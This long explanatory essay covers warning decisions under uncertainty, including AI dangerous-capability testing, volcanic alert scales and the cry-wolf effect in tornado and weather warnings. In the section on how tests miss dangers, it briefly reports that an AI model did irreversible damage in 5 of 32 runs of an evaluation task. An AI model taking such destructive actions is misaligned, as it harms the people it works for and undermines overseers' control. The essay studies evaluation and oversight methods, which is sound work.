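Forecasters had made the opposite trade-off earlier. Glahn (2005) summarises an earlier study by Brooks that found the changes during the 1990s were consistent with a lower threshold for warning, as forecasters caught more tornadoes but issued slightly more false alarms. NOAA, which runs the National Weather Service, missed its 2005 target for false alarms and explained that, with its existing technology, greater accuracy led to more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media found this "tolerable" if warnings came earlier.

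Kaur shows how much a better method can strengthen the evidence from AI tests. If a testing campaign draws out dangerous behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one campaign that finds nothing is as reassuring as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts that each trigger the behaviour in a dangerous model once in a thousand tries and in an acceptable one half as often. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five clean campaigns would be weaker evidence than one clean campaign using the better method. Developers who report only the 90% success rate, which is the same for both methods, leave out the figure readers most need, the success rate against acceptable models.

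Measuring these rates requires a positive control, a reference model that evaluators know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The false-positive rate is even harder to measure, because someone must establish that a model is harmless without relying on the test being evaluated.

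### How tests miss dangers

In the biology example, a negative result lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 0.4%, but only because the test catches four out of five dangerous models. A single run of a test can be far less sensitive. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports on a task in which Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs. An auditor who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time. If the biology test were that insensitive, a negative result would lower the probability only from 2% to 1.8%. Repeating the task helps because the failures seem to vary by chance. At the same rate, an auditor who did ten independent runs would miss the problem 18% of the time. With only 32 runs, however, the true rate could be anywhere between 5% and 33%.

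Sensitivity can also decline as AI models improve. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places all dangers on one scale of severity. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is high if evaluators test that part thoroughly. The paper estimates how dangerous an AI model is by the highest level at which any test detected danger, which is a lower bound on the true level.

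If a model's real danger level is y and evaluators should act at level y*, they will miss that the model has crossed the threshold when every test between the two levels fails to detect it. With a constant detection rate k, the probability of a miss is e^(−k(y − y*)). Thorough testing just above the threshold therefore matters most, because tests far below it cannot show that a model has crossed it.

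Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. In their weaker scenario, where k is 0.5, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of not having detected the crossing by the time the danger reaches 10. If testing is thin above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the money to design harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. It exceeds 80% if the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested range. Detection can also come late. When danger rose by one level per step, the average delay was 1.5 steps in the weaker scenario and 0.5 steps in a scenario with four times the detection rate.

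The model assumes that there are no false positives, so it cannot be used to estimate how many warnings would be wrong. Its percentages are only illustrative, because Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer detection rates from real evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. The more useful result is that evaluators fall behind if they put all their resources into testing for today's dangers, and miss the approach to a distant threshold if they test only for that threshold. The paper also describes how developers working to a tight deadline can waste a correct detection by dismissing the first warnings as false positives and looking for evidence to justify the dismissal.

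*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) added real data on costs. Tasks that take a human twice as long tend to cost about twice as much to run, so evaluators who are short of money may drop the hardest tasks first. In Bova's simulations, models crossed the threshold when they could do tasks that take a human about two weeks. Evaluators who used a weighted average of success rates detected the crossing late, or never, unless they had close to a full budget. Those who fitted a curve to how success declines with task length detected it on time even after large budget cuts. The comparison probably favors the second method, because the simulated models followed the kind of curve it fits. Still, the result suggests that better statistics could replace some expensive testing.

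Other researchers have asked how much testing it takes to call a capability absent. Kaur uses a rule closely related to the cost–loss rule. The required evidence depends on the prior and on how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse and starts from even odds. To distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one that does so for 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the number is about 92,000. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

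### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows L for an AI-assisted attack, and some people think it has no upper limit. But the rule often needs only a minimum value for L, so not knowing the exact value is a weaker objection than it looks. At a 25% probability and an r of one half, the private notice is justified if the harm would be more than about eight times the cost of the notice. People who disagree about whether the harm would be 50 or 5,000 times the cost can still agree to send it. They also do not have to put a price on lives. Richardson shows that the rule works just as well if people can say which outcomes they prefer and what gambles they would accept between them. Risk-averse people will act at lower probabilities than C/L.

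Any fixed threshold for issuing warnings implies a ratio between the cost of protection and the loss it prevents, even if nobody worked it out. Roulston and Smith cite the UK Met Office, which issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%. That threshold would make sense under the plain rule only if protection cost 60% as much as the damage it prevented, which is hard to believe. They suggest that users' impatience with false alarms might justify the higher threshold. AI developers also lack a worked-out basis for their thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the leading companies often set their capability thresholds without a safety margin, while methods for judging overall risk remain underdeveloped.

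A very large L is a more serious problem. If the harm in the biology example were 2,000 units, the threshold for a private notice would fall to 0.1%. The probability is still 0.4% after a negative test, so the evaluator should send the notice whatever the test shows. If L were infinite, any chance of harm would justify any warning that helped, whatever its downsides. This is not absurd for measures with small downsides, and Anthropic's ASL-3 precaution for Claude Opus 4 worked in a similar way. The rule gives little guidance on measures with large downsides, because a long pause in AI development might also do enormous harm, such as delaying medical treatments by years. People then have to argue about the size of both harms, which no test result will settle.

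Priors are also open to dispute, and an evaluator could choose one to get the answer it wants. A 2% prior would be far too low for a model like Astra, given what earlier models could do. But in the biology example, a positive result justifies the private notice and a negative one does not for any prior between about 0.7% and 35%, so people who start at 1% and 30% should act the same way once they have seen the result. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% ends up at only 1.6% after a positive test and can reasonably ask for a better one. If an evaluator publishes the likelihood ratio, readers can apply it to their own priors and see where they disagree.

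AI evaluators lack a way to check their probabilities afterwards. Palmer and Richardson note in *Decisions, decisions…!* that users of weather forecasts can judge after a season whether acting on them paid off. Economou and colleagues calibrated their rain forecasts against 324 twelve-hour periods from one winter, and the corrected probabilities led to lower losses than the raw ones. AI evaluators have had only a handful of comparable cases, and the models keep changing. When they say 25%, they may be badly wrong without finding out for years. They therefore have reason to state a range and see whether the decision changes within it. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does something similar even for weather. It calculates the value of its forecasts over many cost–loss ratios and does not use the ratio directly as a working threshold.

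The hardest objection to answer seems to be that evaluators do not suffer the losses they are supposed to weigh. Economou and colleagues illustrate it with a second table of losses, for a forecaster who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment. A needless yellow warning loses the forecaster 20 points, four times as much as it loses the householder. Warnings chosen to suit the householder would stay at green before 3% of heavy rainfalls, and warnings chosen to suit the forecaster would do so before 25%. Both sets would go to amber or red before about 1% of the periods with little rain, so the forecaster's warnings would not reduce serious false alarms. The tables are invented, but an AI evaluator has similar motives. One that depends on a developer for access may lose it after a false alarm, whereas a missed danger would harm strangers. An evaluator that depends on publicity might instead warn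 too often.

One answer is to leave as much of the decision as possible to the recipients. If the evaluator reports a probability, each recipient can compare it with their own costs, as Richardson, and Roulston and Smith, recommend. Recipients differ in which errors they would rather tolerate. On the rules that decide which companies need an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some people would rather tolerate needless audits and others would rather tolerate missed dangers. But an evaluator that has found something alarming must still decide whether to contact anyone. It can base that decision on a table of losses that represents the public's interests, published before testing begins. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) describes a mathematical method for constructing such tables, for typical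 users and for particular ones. An earlier draft of the paper argues that an agency that cannot put numbers on the losses has no right to issue warnings. That is too strict for AI, where it would silence nearly everyone, but an evaluator could at least say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

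## How do volcanic alert levels work, and where do they fail?

Most observatories sum up what they know as an alert level on a published scale of how active or dangerous a volcano is, rather than as probabilities. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) traces the idea to Mount St Helens in the United States. After its 1980 eruption, scientists accurately warned of 19 of 21 further explosions, some of them three weeks ahead, and this encouraged them to build a scale. The UN's disaster relief office published one of the first scales in 1985. The scales now in use differ so much that Level 3 in New Zealand means the volcano is erupting, while Level 3 in Japan means people are ordered to keep off the mountain.

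### From instruments to a response

Seismometers record earthquakes, tiltmeters show whether the ground is swelling, and other sensors measure gases. From these readings, scientists must infer what is happening several kilometres underground. Long Valley, a huge volcanic crater in eastern California, had swarms of earthquakes in the early 1980s. Some scientists blamed rising magma (molten rock), while others thought the Earth's crust was stretching and cracking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*.

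At US Geological Survey (USGS) observatories, the scientist in charge chooses the alert level, usually after the staff have reached a consensus. In New Zealand, the scientists vote. USGS staff then phone the most important agencies in a set order, which differs between observatories, and email a written bulletin to everybody else. The calls let officials ask why the level has changed. The recipients decide how to respond. A park manager may close a trail, an airline may load extra fuel for a detour, and a civil authority may order an evacuation.

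Each step takes time. A Forest Service employee complained to Fearnley that officials in 2004 debated three sentences of a statement when "we just need to know that something has changed". The observatory may also have to act on its own alert. At Long Valley, a yellow level once required the USGS to set up a local observatory and staff it around the clock. During one crisis, colleagues in Hawaii had already gathered their winter clothes when the unrest began to fade. The USGS estimates that about one in six episodes of such unrest worldwide ends in an eruption, so most of these preparations will look unnecessary afterwards.

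### Three national scales

The United States has one scale for people on the ground and another for aircraft.

| Ground level | What it means | Aviation colour | What it means for aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Usual quiet state | Green | Usual quiet state |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background | Yellow | Unrest above the known background |
| Watch | Growing unrest that makes an eruption more likely, or an eruption with limited hazards | Orange | Growing unrest that makes an eruption more likely, or an eruption with little or no ash |
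| Warning | Hazardous eruption imminent, under way or suspected | Red | Eruption with a lot of ash imminent, under way or suspected |

The ground alert level and the aviation colour code usually move together, but lava that threatens houses can justify a ground level of Warning with an aviation colour of only Orange if the eruption produces little ash. The colours are older than the ground levels. In December 1989, ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, which dropped 4 km before the crew restarted them, 1 km above the nearby peaks. The head of the Alaska observatory then proposed a code of four colours. At a staff meeting the next morning, specialists expanded it into a six-by-six matrix to include all their subjects, but they later went back to four colours. The International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted the code worldwide.

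New Zealand and Japan both use numbers, but not for the same thing.

| Level | New Zealand | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No unrest | (not used) |
| 1 | Minor unrest | Be aware that activity could increase |
| 2 | Moderate to heightened unrest | Keep away from the crater |
| 3 | Minor eruption | Keep away from the volcano |
| 4 | Moderate eruption | Prepare to evacuate; people who need more time leave |
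| 5 | Major eruption | Evacuate |

GNS Science, the institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, sets the alert level by what the volcano is doing, so an eruption of a given size gets the same level wherever it happens. The volcanic field under Auckland, a city of 1.4 million people, will therefore probably never reach Level 5, even though a minor eruption there could do far more damage than a major one on an uninhabited island. The Japan Meteorological Agency instead ties each level to a protective action, so people can follow it without knowing any volcanology. Mount Ontake was at Level 1, then labelled "Normal", when it erupted in 2014 and killed hikers. The agency changed the label afterwards.

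### What the designers have to choose

Most scales describe the present, but the people who use them mainly want to know what will happen next. The American Watch level is meant to do both, which can make it misleading. Fearnley and Beaven describe a pilot from Alaska who saw, while flying to Hawaii, that Kilauea was at Orange. In Alaska, Orange usually meant a possible ash eruption, so he expected to be diverted. He landed without trouble and later learned that Kilauea had been erupting the whole time, with a very small plume.

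In New Zealand, forecasts appear in the volcanic alert bulletin but do not affect the alert level. Some emergency managers admitted that they often did not read a bulletin if the level had not changed, so they could miss a forecast of an imminent eruption at a volcano still on Level 1. Whakaari was at Level 2 when it erupted in December 2019 and killed 22 people. The record elsewhere is also weak. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2018) examined alerts from 1990 to 2013. According to Fearnley and Beaven, it found that only 30% of the warnings before larger eruptions accurately reflected the hazard. How good or bad that is depends on what one expects from alert levels, which are mostly not meant to forecast eruptions.

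Designers also have to decide whether alert levels should include advice on what to do. Japan and Indonesia include it, and the Caribbean island of Montserrat assigns zones levels that determine who may enter. Including advice saves time in an emergency, but it means that whoever sets the level at least partly decides who has to leave home. New Zealand keeps advice out of its scale because GNS Science, which sets the levels, has no authority over evacuations. At Popocatépetl, Mexico has tried to suit different readers by using seven levels for the authorities and three colours for the public.

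Agencies also choose between fixed triggers and judgement when setting alert levels. Long Valley used to have a colour code with numerical thresholds and, unusually, expiry times. According to the USGS, Red lasted one more day after activity dropped below the threshold, Orange seven and Yellow fourteen, so everyone could predict when the level would fall. But a scale can have precise triggers without giving a precise forecast. In an earlier plan for Long Valley, from 1991, the USGS said it had not tried to calculate the probability of an eruption at each level, because nobody had recorded what came before the last eruptions, 500 to 600 years ago. Many scales rely on judgement, using words such as "slight" or "elevated", and two competent scientists can disagree about whether a reading fits them.

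### One scale for five American observatories

Until 2006, American volcano observatories used scales they had developed locally. The USGS then required all five observatories (Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone) to use the ground scale and the aviation code, because it wanted consistent terms across the country. Aviation was standardising at the time, and so was American emergency management after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

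Fearnley (2011), in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, concluded that the USGS observatories applied the standard scale in non-standard ways because their social, political and institutional conditions differed so much. Between 2007 and 2009, Fearnley visited the observatories, sat in on meetings, read internal emails released under freedom-of-information law and conducted 93 interviews with scientists and with users such as emergency managers, park staff and aviation officials.

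The scale also covers only unrest and eruptions. Gas and lahars (volcanic mudflows) can kill people without either, so several observatories added separate warnings for these hazards. In Hawaii, where Kilauea erupted almost constantly, the level stayed at Watch for so long that some users stopped paying attention to it.

Scientists and users also disagreed about what an alert level was. The scientists meant it as a short description of the volcano, but the users, who had many other duties, took it as a measure of how urgently they had to read the rest of the information. Several people on both sides thought that they communicated mostly through telephone calls, joint plans and regular meetings, and that the level was mainly a reason to start talking. One manager called it "the excuse to get into communications and dialogue".

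The interviews are good evidence of how people used the standard scale, but not of whether it made anyone safer. The interviewees had also worked with it for three years at most. Fearnley and her colleagues recommended keeping a national scale but making it less prescriptive, with bulletins that each observatory could adapt to local needs. For similar reasons, the world has no common scale for hazards on the ground. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories' *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* cites differences in volcanoes, monitoring, languages and even the symbolism of colours.

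### How New Zealand revised its scale

In July 2014, New Zealand replaced its two volcanic alert scales, one for frequently active volcanoes and one for volcanoes that might reawaken, with a single scale. A doctoral researcher spent three years observing GNS Science's staff as they set levels, and interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users. Most interviewees were fairly satisfied with the old system, but they found the table wordy, and the same number could mean different things on the two scales.

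The old scale's worst gap was at the frequently active volcanoes, which were nearly always at Level 1. "There's nowhere to go until it erupts," one scientist said. The new scale therefore has a second level of unrest. It also replaces a technical list of warning signs, which scientists had debated at length, with a short description of the likely hazards. The designers made the table purple because that colour was not too reassuring and did not appear in the aviation code or on hazard maps.

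The researchers also asked whether the levels should measure the volcano's activity, the position of the magma, the hazard, the risk to people, or a mixture. Scientists clearly preferred activity, which they could observe. Users slightly preferred a mixture of activity and hazard. Risk came last, apparently because it seemed too uncertain to estimate. Only 17 people gave a ranking, so the preferences may not be typical, and the researchers did not ask the public. The final scale is based on activity, as the scientists preferred, with hazards added for the users. A single scale probably suits New Zealand better than the United States, because one observatory runs New Zealand's scale and the same few officials often deal with several volcanoes.

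### Should scientists weigh the consequences?

American and New Zealand scientists are supposed to choose an alert level on scientific grounds, but in practice they also consider how people will respond to it. Users told Fearnley that American observatories tended to wait for more certainty because an alert counts as a formal warning under federal law. When a New Zealand volcano was close to the line between two levels, some scientists hesitated to vote for the higher one because it might be a false alarm, while others voted for it as a precaution.

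Fearnley argues that scientists and officials should do this weighing openly and agree on the level together, so that both understand the doubts and costs behind it. Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's national institute for geophysics and volcanology, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that magma does not rise in four or five steps, so the levels have no scientific meaning and matter only because they trigger actions such as closures and evacuations. Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise levels more freely so that protective action can start while scientists are still unsure. Papale says this advice shows that a volcanologist who raises the level is making a political decision without a mandate from society.

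Papale argues that scientists should publish probabilities, with their uncertainty, based "exclusively on scientific knowledge". Officials would then set the probabilities at which they act by weighing costs against benefits, much as in the cost–loss rule. Scientists estimated the probability of an eruption this way each day during a 2014 exercise for Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples. Papale still accepts alert levels where speed matters most, as in aviation, or where precautions are cheap.

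Fearnley and Beaven reply that nobody can keep the roles so separate in practice, because scientists need to know what officials have to decide in order to give them useful information. They also suggest that Papale's view reflects his workplace, which exists mainly to do research, whereas the USGS has a duty to serve the public. That may explain his view, but it does not make him wrong. A more serious problem is that the same pressure can distort both probabilities and alert levels. A scientist who fears a false alarm can report 30% as 20%. Even so, colleagues can challenge a number more easily than a word like "heightened".

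Papale and Fearnley disagree less than it seems, because Papale also wants scientists and officials to work together for years before a crisis. In that time, the two groups could agree on what should happen at each probability, which would address much of Fearnley's concern. During the crisis, the scientists could then estimate the probability without having to consider how a warning would affect tourism.

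### Guadeloupe, 1976

The French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe had few instruments and no accepted emergency plan when its volcano, La Soufrière, became restless in 1975. According to Beauducel (2008), 25,000 people fled on their own initiative after the first explosion, on 8 July 1976. Nearly all of them were back two weeks later. Then scientists mistakenly reported "fresh glass" in an ash sample, which would have meant that new magma was close to the surface. Other signs also suggested that pressure was building. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and the evacuees stayed away for four to six months. The volcano produced 26 explosions of steam and old rock but no magma, and nobody died.

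*Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, by Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), puts the cost of the evacuation at 60% of the island's annual GDP per head, apparently averaged over the whole population. This excludes uninsured belongings and grazing livestock. The town of Basse-Terre suffered longest, partly because the evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move its banana exports to another port. Many residents felt abandoned, and some still believe that politicians exaggerated the danger.

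The scientists made matters worse by quarrelling in public. Haroun Tazieff, a well-known volcanologist, said the worst was over, while a group led by Claude Allègre warned of a catastrophe. Times Higher Education's *In the shadow of the volcano* notes that Tazieff turned out to be right and that such rivalries damaged volcanology's reputation. But the evidence at the time did not clearly favour either side. A later reanalysis combined the observations available on 31 August 1976 and gave a probability of about 0.5 for no eruption and 0.4 for an eruption of magma. The experts who supplied its inputs knew how the crisis had ended, but if that affected their judgments, it probably made them less worried.

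If the probability of an eruption was 0.4 and leaving would have prevented all the harm, the cost–loss rule favours evacuation when the expected harm from an eruption is more than 2.5 times the cost of leaving. That threshold is about one and a half years of the island's output. Not every eruption of magma would have been that destructive, but in 1902 one on nearby Martinique killed almost everyone in the town of Saint-Pierre. The evacuation was therefore defensible even though it was a false alarm, as Komorowski and colleagues also conclude. Keeping people away for months is harder to defend unless somebody kept repeating the calculation. The crisis brought more money for monitoring and research, according to SwissEduc's *Guadeloupe and Martinique*.

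### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

The lowest volcano alert level caused an uproar at Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort on the edge of Long Valley. In May 1980, four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had shaken the area. Scientists then found that the valley floor had risen by 25 cm, and more earthquakes followed. In late May 1982 the USGS issued a Notice of Potential Volcanic Hazard. The scale then had three levels, Notice, Watch and Warning, and the USGS defined a Notice to mean that the evidence was "insufficient to suggest that a hazardous event is imminent". Residents and local officials first read about the Notice in the Los Angeles Times, because the formal message was still passing through the state and federal governments.

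The volcano did not erupt. The Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022) reports that hotels and restaurants had signs saying geologists were not welcome, and that locals called the US Geological Survey the "United States Guessing Survey". An estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody would put a bomb in his car. Estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as 50%, and about 40% of residents reportedly left over the next two years.

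Evidence that volcanic alerts harm local economies is mixed. *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* found that hazard notices reduced investment and that homeowners believed their houses had lost value, but that the number of recreational visits did not change. *The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts* (2021), which used data from 1974 to 2016 for three American volcanic areas, including Long Valley, found that raised alert levels lowered house prices. Even low levels had short-term effects, according to the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb. The study used a Colorado ski town as a comparison, which helps rule out national slumps, such as the 1982 recession, as the cause. The comparison is less useful for ruling out local earthquakes, which might have put off buyers even without an alert.

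In October 1983 the USGS abolished the three levels. It kept a single formal Hazard Warning, for threats that required a timely response, and passed on lesser concerns informally. According to the Los Angeles Times, headquarters made the change without consulting the scientists studying Long Valley. A local politician, Gary Flynn, said that he and others had lobbied hard with calls and letters, but the agency's director denied that this had swayed him. The director said the old scale came from weather forecasting and did not suit hazards that nobody could forecast. His argument is reasonable, but the timing was bad. Nine months earlier, scientists had nearly raised Long Valley to Watch, and now there was no official step between an informal message and a full warning.

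The authorities also built a second road out of town in case an eruption blocked the first. Flynn took credit for naming it the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop", so that visitors would not think about volcanoes.

The 1991 response plan brought back more levels and specified whom the scientists had to call at each one. Hill spent years travelling to the town to talk to residents and officials, and most people accepted that the hazard was real only after more than a decade of meetings, field trips and further earthquakes. In 2019 officials and emergency workers from the region attended a course on volcanic crises at the Mammoth Lakes fire station.

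## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

False alarms probably make people respond a little less to later warnings. The effect is small in controlled experiments, and researchers who study tornado warnings disagree about whether it exists outside the laboratory. The evacuation of Guadeloupe and the notice at Mammoth Lakes show that a false alarm can leave people angry for years, but they don't show that those people would have ignored the next warning.

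### From threatened shocks to tornadoes

Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the original account in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he threatened people with painful shocks in the laboratory and then called the shocks off. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible. This shows how a person alone learns to distrust an alarm, but in a real emergency people also look at what others are doing. When an agency in Hawaii mistakenly announced an incoming missile in January 2018, neighbours talked in driveways and searched online for confirmation.

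American tornadoes offer a more realistic test, because about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical distance from the average), they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. Fewer false alarms and longer lead times seemed to matter about equally. They therefore doubted that the weather service could save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. Casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people stop listening, because casualty figures don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

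*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports telephone interviews with 804 people about what they had done in response to 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. The interviews took place within a month of each event. People were less likely to have acted in counties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The paper estimates that a ten-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

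That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from 804 interviews. The researchers sampled one county per event, so they had at most 17 different false-alarm ratios to compare. They also did not adjust for the strength of the storm. Some people described a violent tornado and others a warning with no tornado, and seeing a funnel cloud gives people an extra reason to shelter. The response rate was 11%, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

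Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, 87% of the tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over the previous five years had been false alarms, but a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. A rough calculation from the published odds and p-values suggests that the surveys were large enough that they would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported.

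### Two experiments with money at stake

In an experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms each person receives. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which psychology students managed a town's roads in a computer game. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the full procedure. On each of 60 nights, the students chose whether to spend $1,000 of virtual money on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000. By the cost–loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

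Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended applying salt when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The analysis covered 354 students.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Advice to salt that was a false alarm | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
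| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the choices of students who received advice matched it no more closely than those of students who received none. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance was highest at intermediate false-alarm rates. Students with the most false alarms had some reason to disobey, because the computer's advice was to salt on 56 of 60 nights, including many when salt was not worth its price. With the fewest false alarms, the computer missed most of the freezing nights. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling false alarms a "subtle contributing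 factor" when people ignore warnings.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, which they would lose if extreme weather came and they had no protection. They saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, then stated the most they would pay for protection. Their earnings depended on the result of one season, which the computer picked at the end.

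For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, one received too many warnings and one received too few. About 25% of the warnings were false alarms in the accurate group and 58% in the group that received too many. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups had to come from their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in seasons 1 to 9 | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
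|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

A history of false alarms reduced what people would pay for protection after a warning by about 8%. This effect is small by statistical convention (0.2 standard deviations), but it lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons affected the final decision about as much as those in the last three. Misses, by contrast, made people pay more for protection, whether or not they received a warning.

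We can use this result to estimate how much the fear of crying wolf should raise the threshold for a warning. The 8% drop followed about three extra false alarms, or roughly 2.5% for each. In the earlier biology example, a warning about a flagged model prevented 2.5 units of harm on average. If one false alarm made each of the next five such warnings 2.5% less effective, together they would prevent about 0.3 fewer units of harm. Adding that to the harm a false alarm already does raises the threshold from 10% to about 13%. Points in a game are a poor proxy for safety measures at an AI company, so the true figure could be quite different. But an effect of this size would justify only slightly more caution about warning, and it wouldn't justify waiting for proof.

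### Why the results disagree

The tornado researchers were partly measuring different things, because a county's actual false-alarm ratio is almost unrelated to the ratio its residents perceive. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and those in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65% chose 1 or 2, although the actual ratio was over 50% in most of the areas.

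This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result puzzling, because the actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did and the perceived ratio did not. People might become less responsive without keeping count, or the counties might have differed in some other way. Lim and colleagues even found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously also notice more of the false ones. But Lim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

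People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to how they will act. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions. Yet 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which can use up the few minutes a tornado warning provides. In Carnation, a small city in Washington State, the siren for a nearby dam went off by mistake eight times in about four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody coming. One resident, who had feared for her life the first time, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Carnation is only one town, but its residents were responding to real sirens.

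Researchers and the public do not agree on what a false alarm is. The weather service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or time, or if nobody can confirm that there was one. A family that watches a tornado pass through the next town may well think the warning was right. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described it as a warning given without good reason, and a few of them spoke of lies. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

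Finally, places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that affect safety. A remote county far from a weather radar might receive worse warnings and have flimsier houses, so its residents would suffer more casualties even if they obeyed every warning. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for such differences as far as their data allowed, but they could not rule all of them out. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning people to forecasts regardless of who they were or where they lived. The small effect they found is therefore better evidence on whether false alarms cause a weaker response than the larger effect in the casualty data. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a real emergency, because their participants spent 14 minutes online with a few pounds at stake.

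### What softens the effect

People seem to forgive a false alarm more readily if they know why it happened. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie writes that people who understand the reason for a false alarm will usually respond just as well to the next warning. She distinguishes a single false alarm from a series, which is harder to explain away. LeClerc cites a study that also found car drivers were more tolerant of false alarms when they recognised the cause. Explanations would be easy to try, but Trainor and colleagues point out that the US weather service had no routine way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, let alone why.

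The experimental evidence for stating a probability is stronger than the evidence for reducing false alarms. In the salting game, some of the students who were advised to salt when the chance of freezing reached 20% also saw the probability. They followed the advice more closely, and their decisions had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice and $920 for perfect play. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing the probability reduced false alarms but lowered the expected cost only to $1,033, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the British experiment, too, people responded much more strongly to the stated probability than to their history of false alarms. However, people who had experienced many misses offered a lot for protection once they were warned, and gave less weight to the stated probability.

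Giving a probability can make people less likely to act when the danger is unlikely but severe. In an earlier version of the salting game, salting was worth the money once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. LeClerc found that students who saw a chance of 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. AI evaluators will often have to warn about a low probability that still justifies action, so they should probably give the probability and explain why it is high enough to act on.

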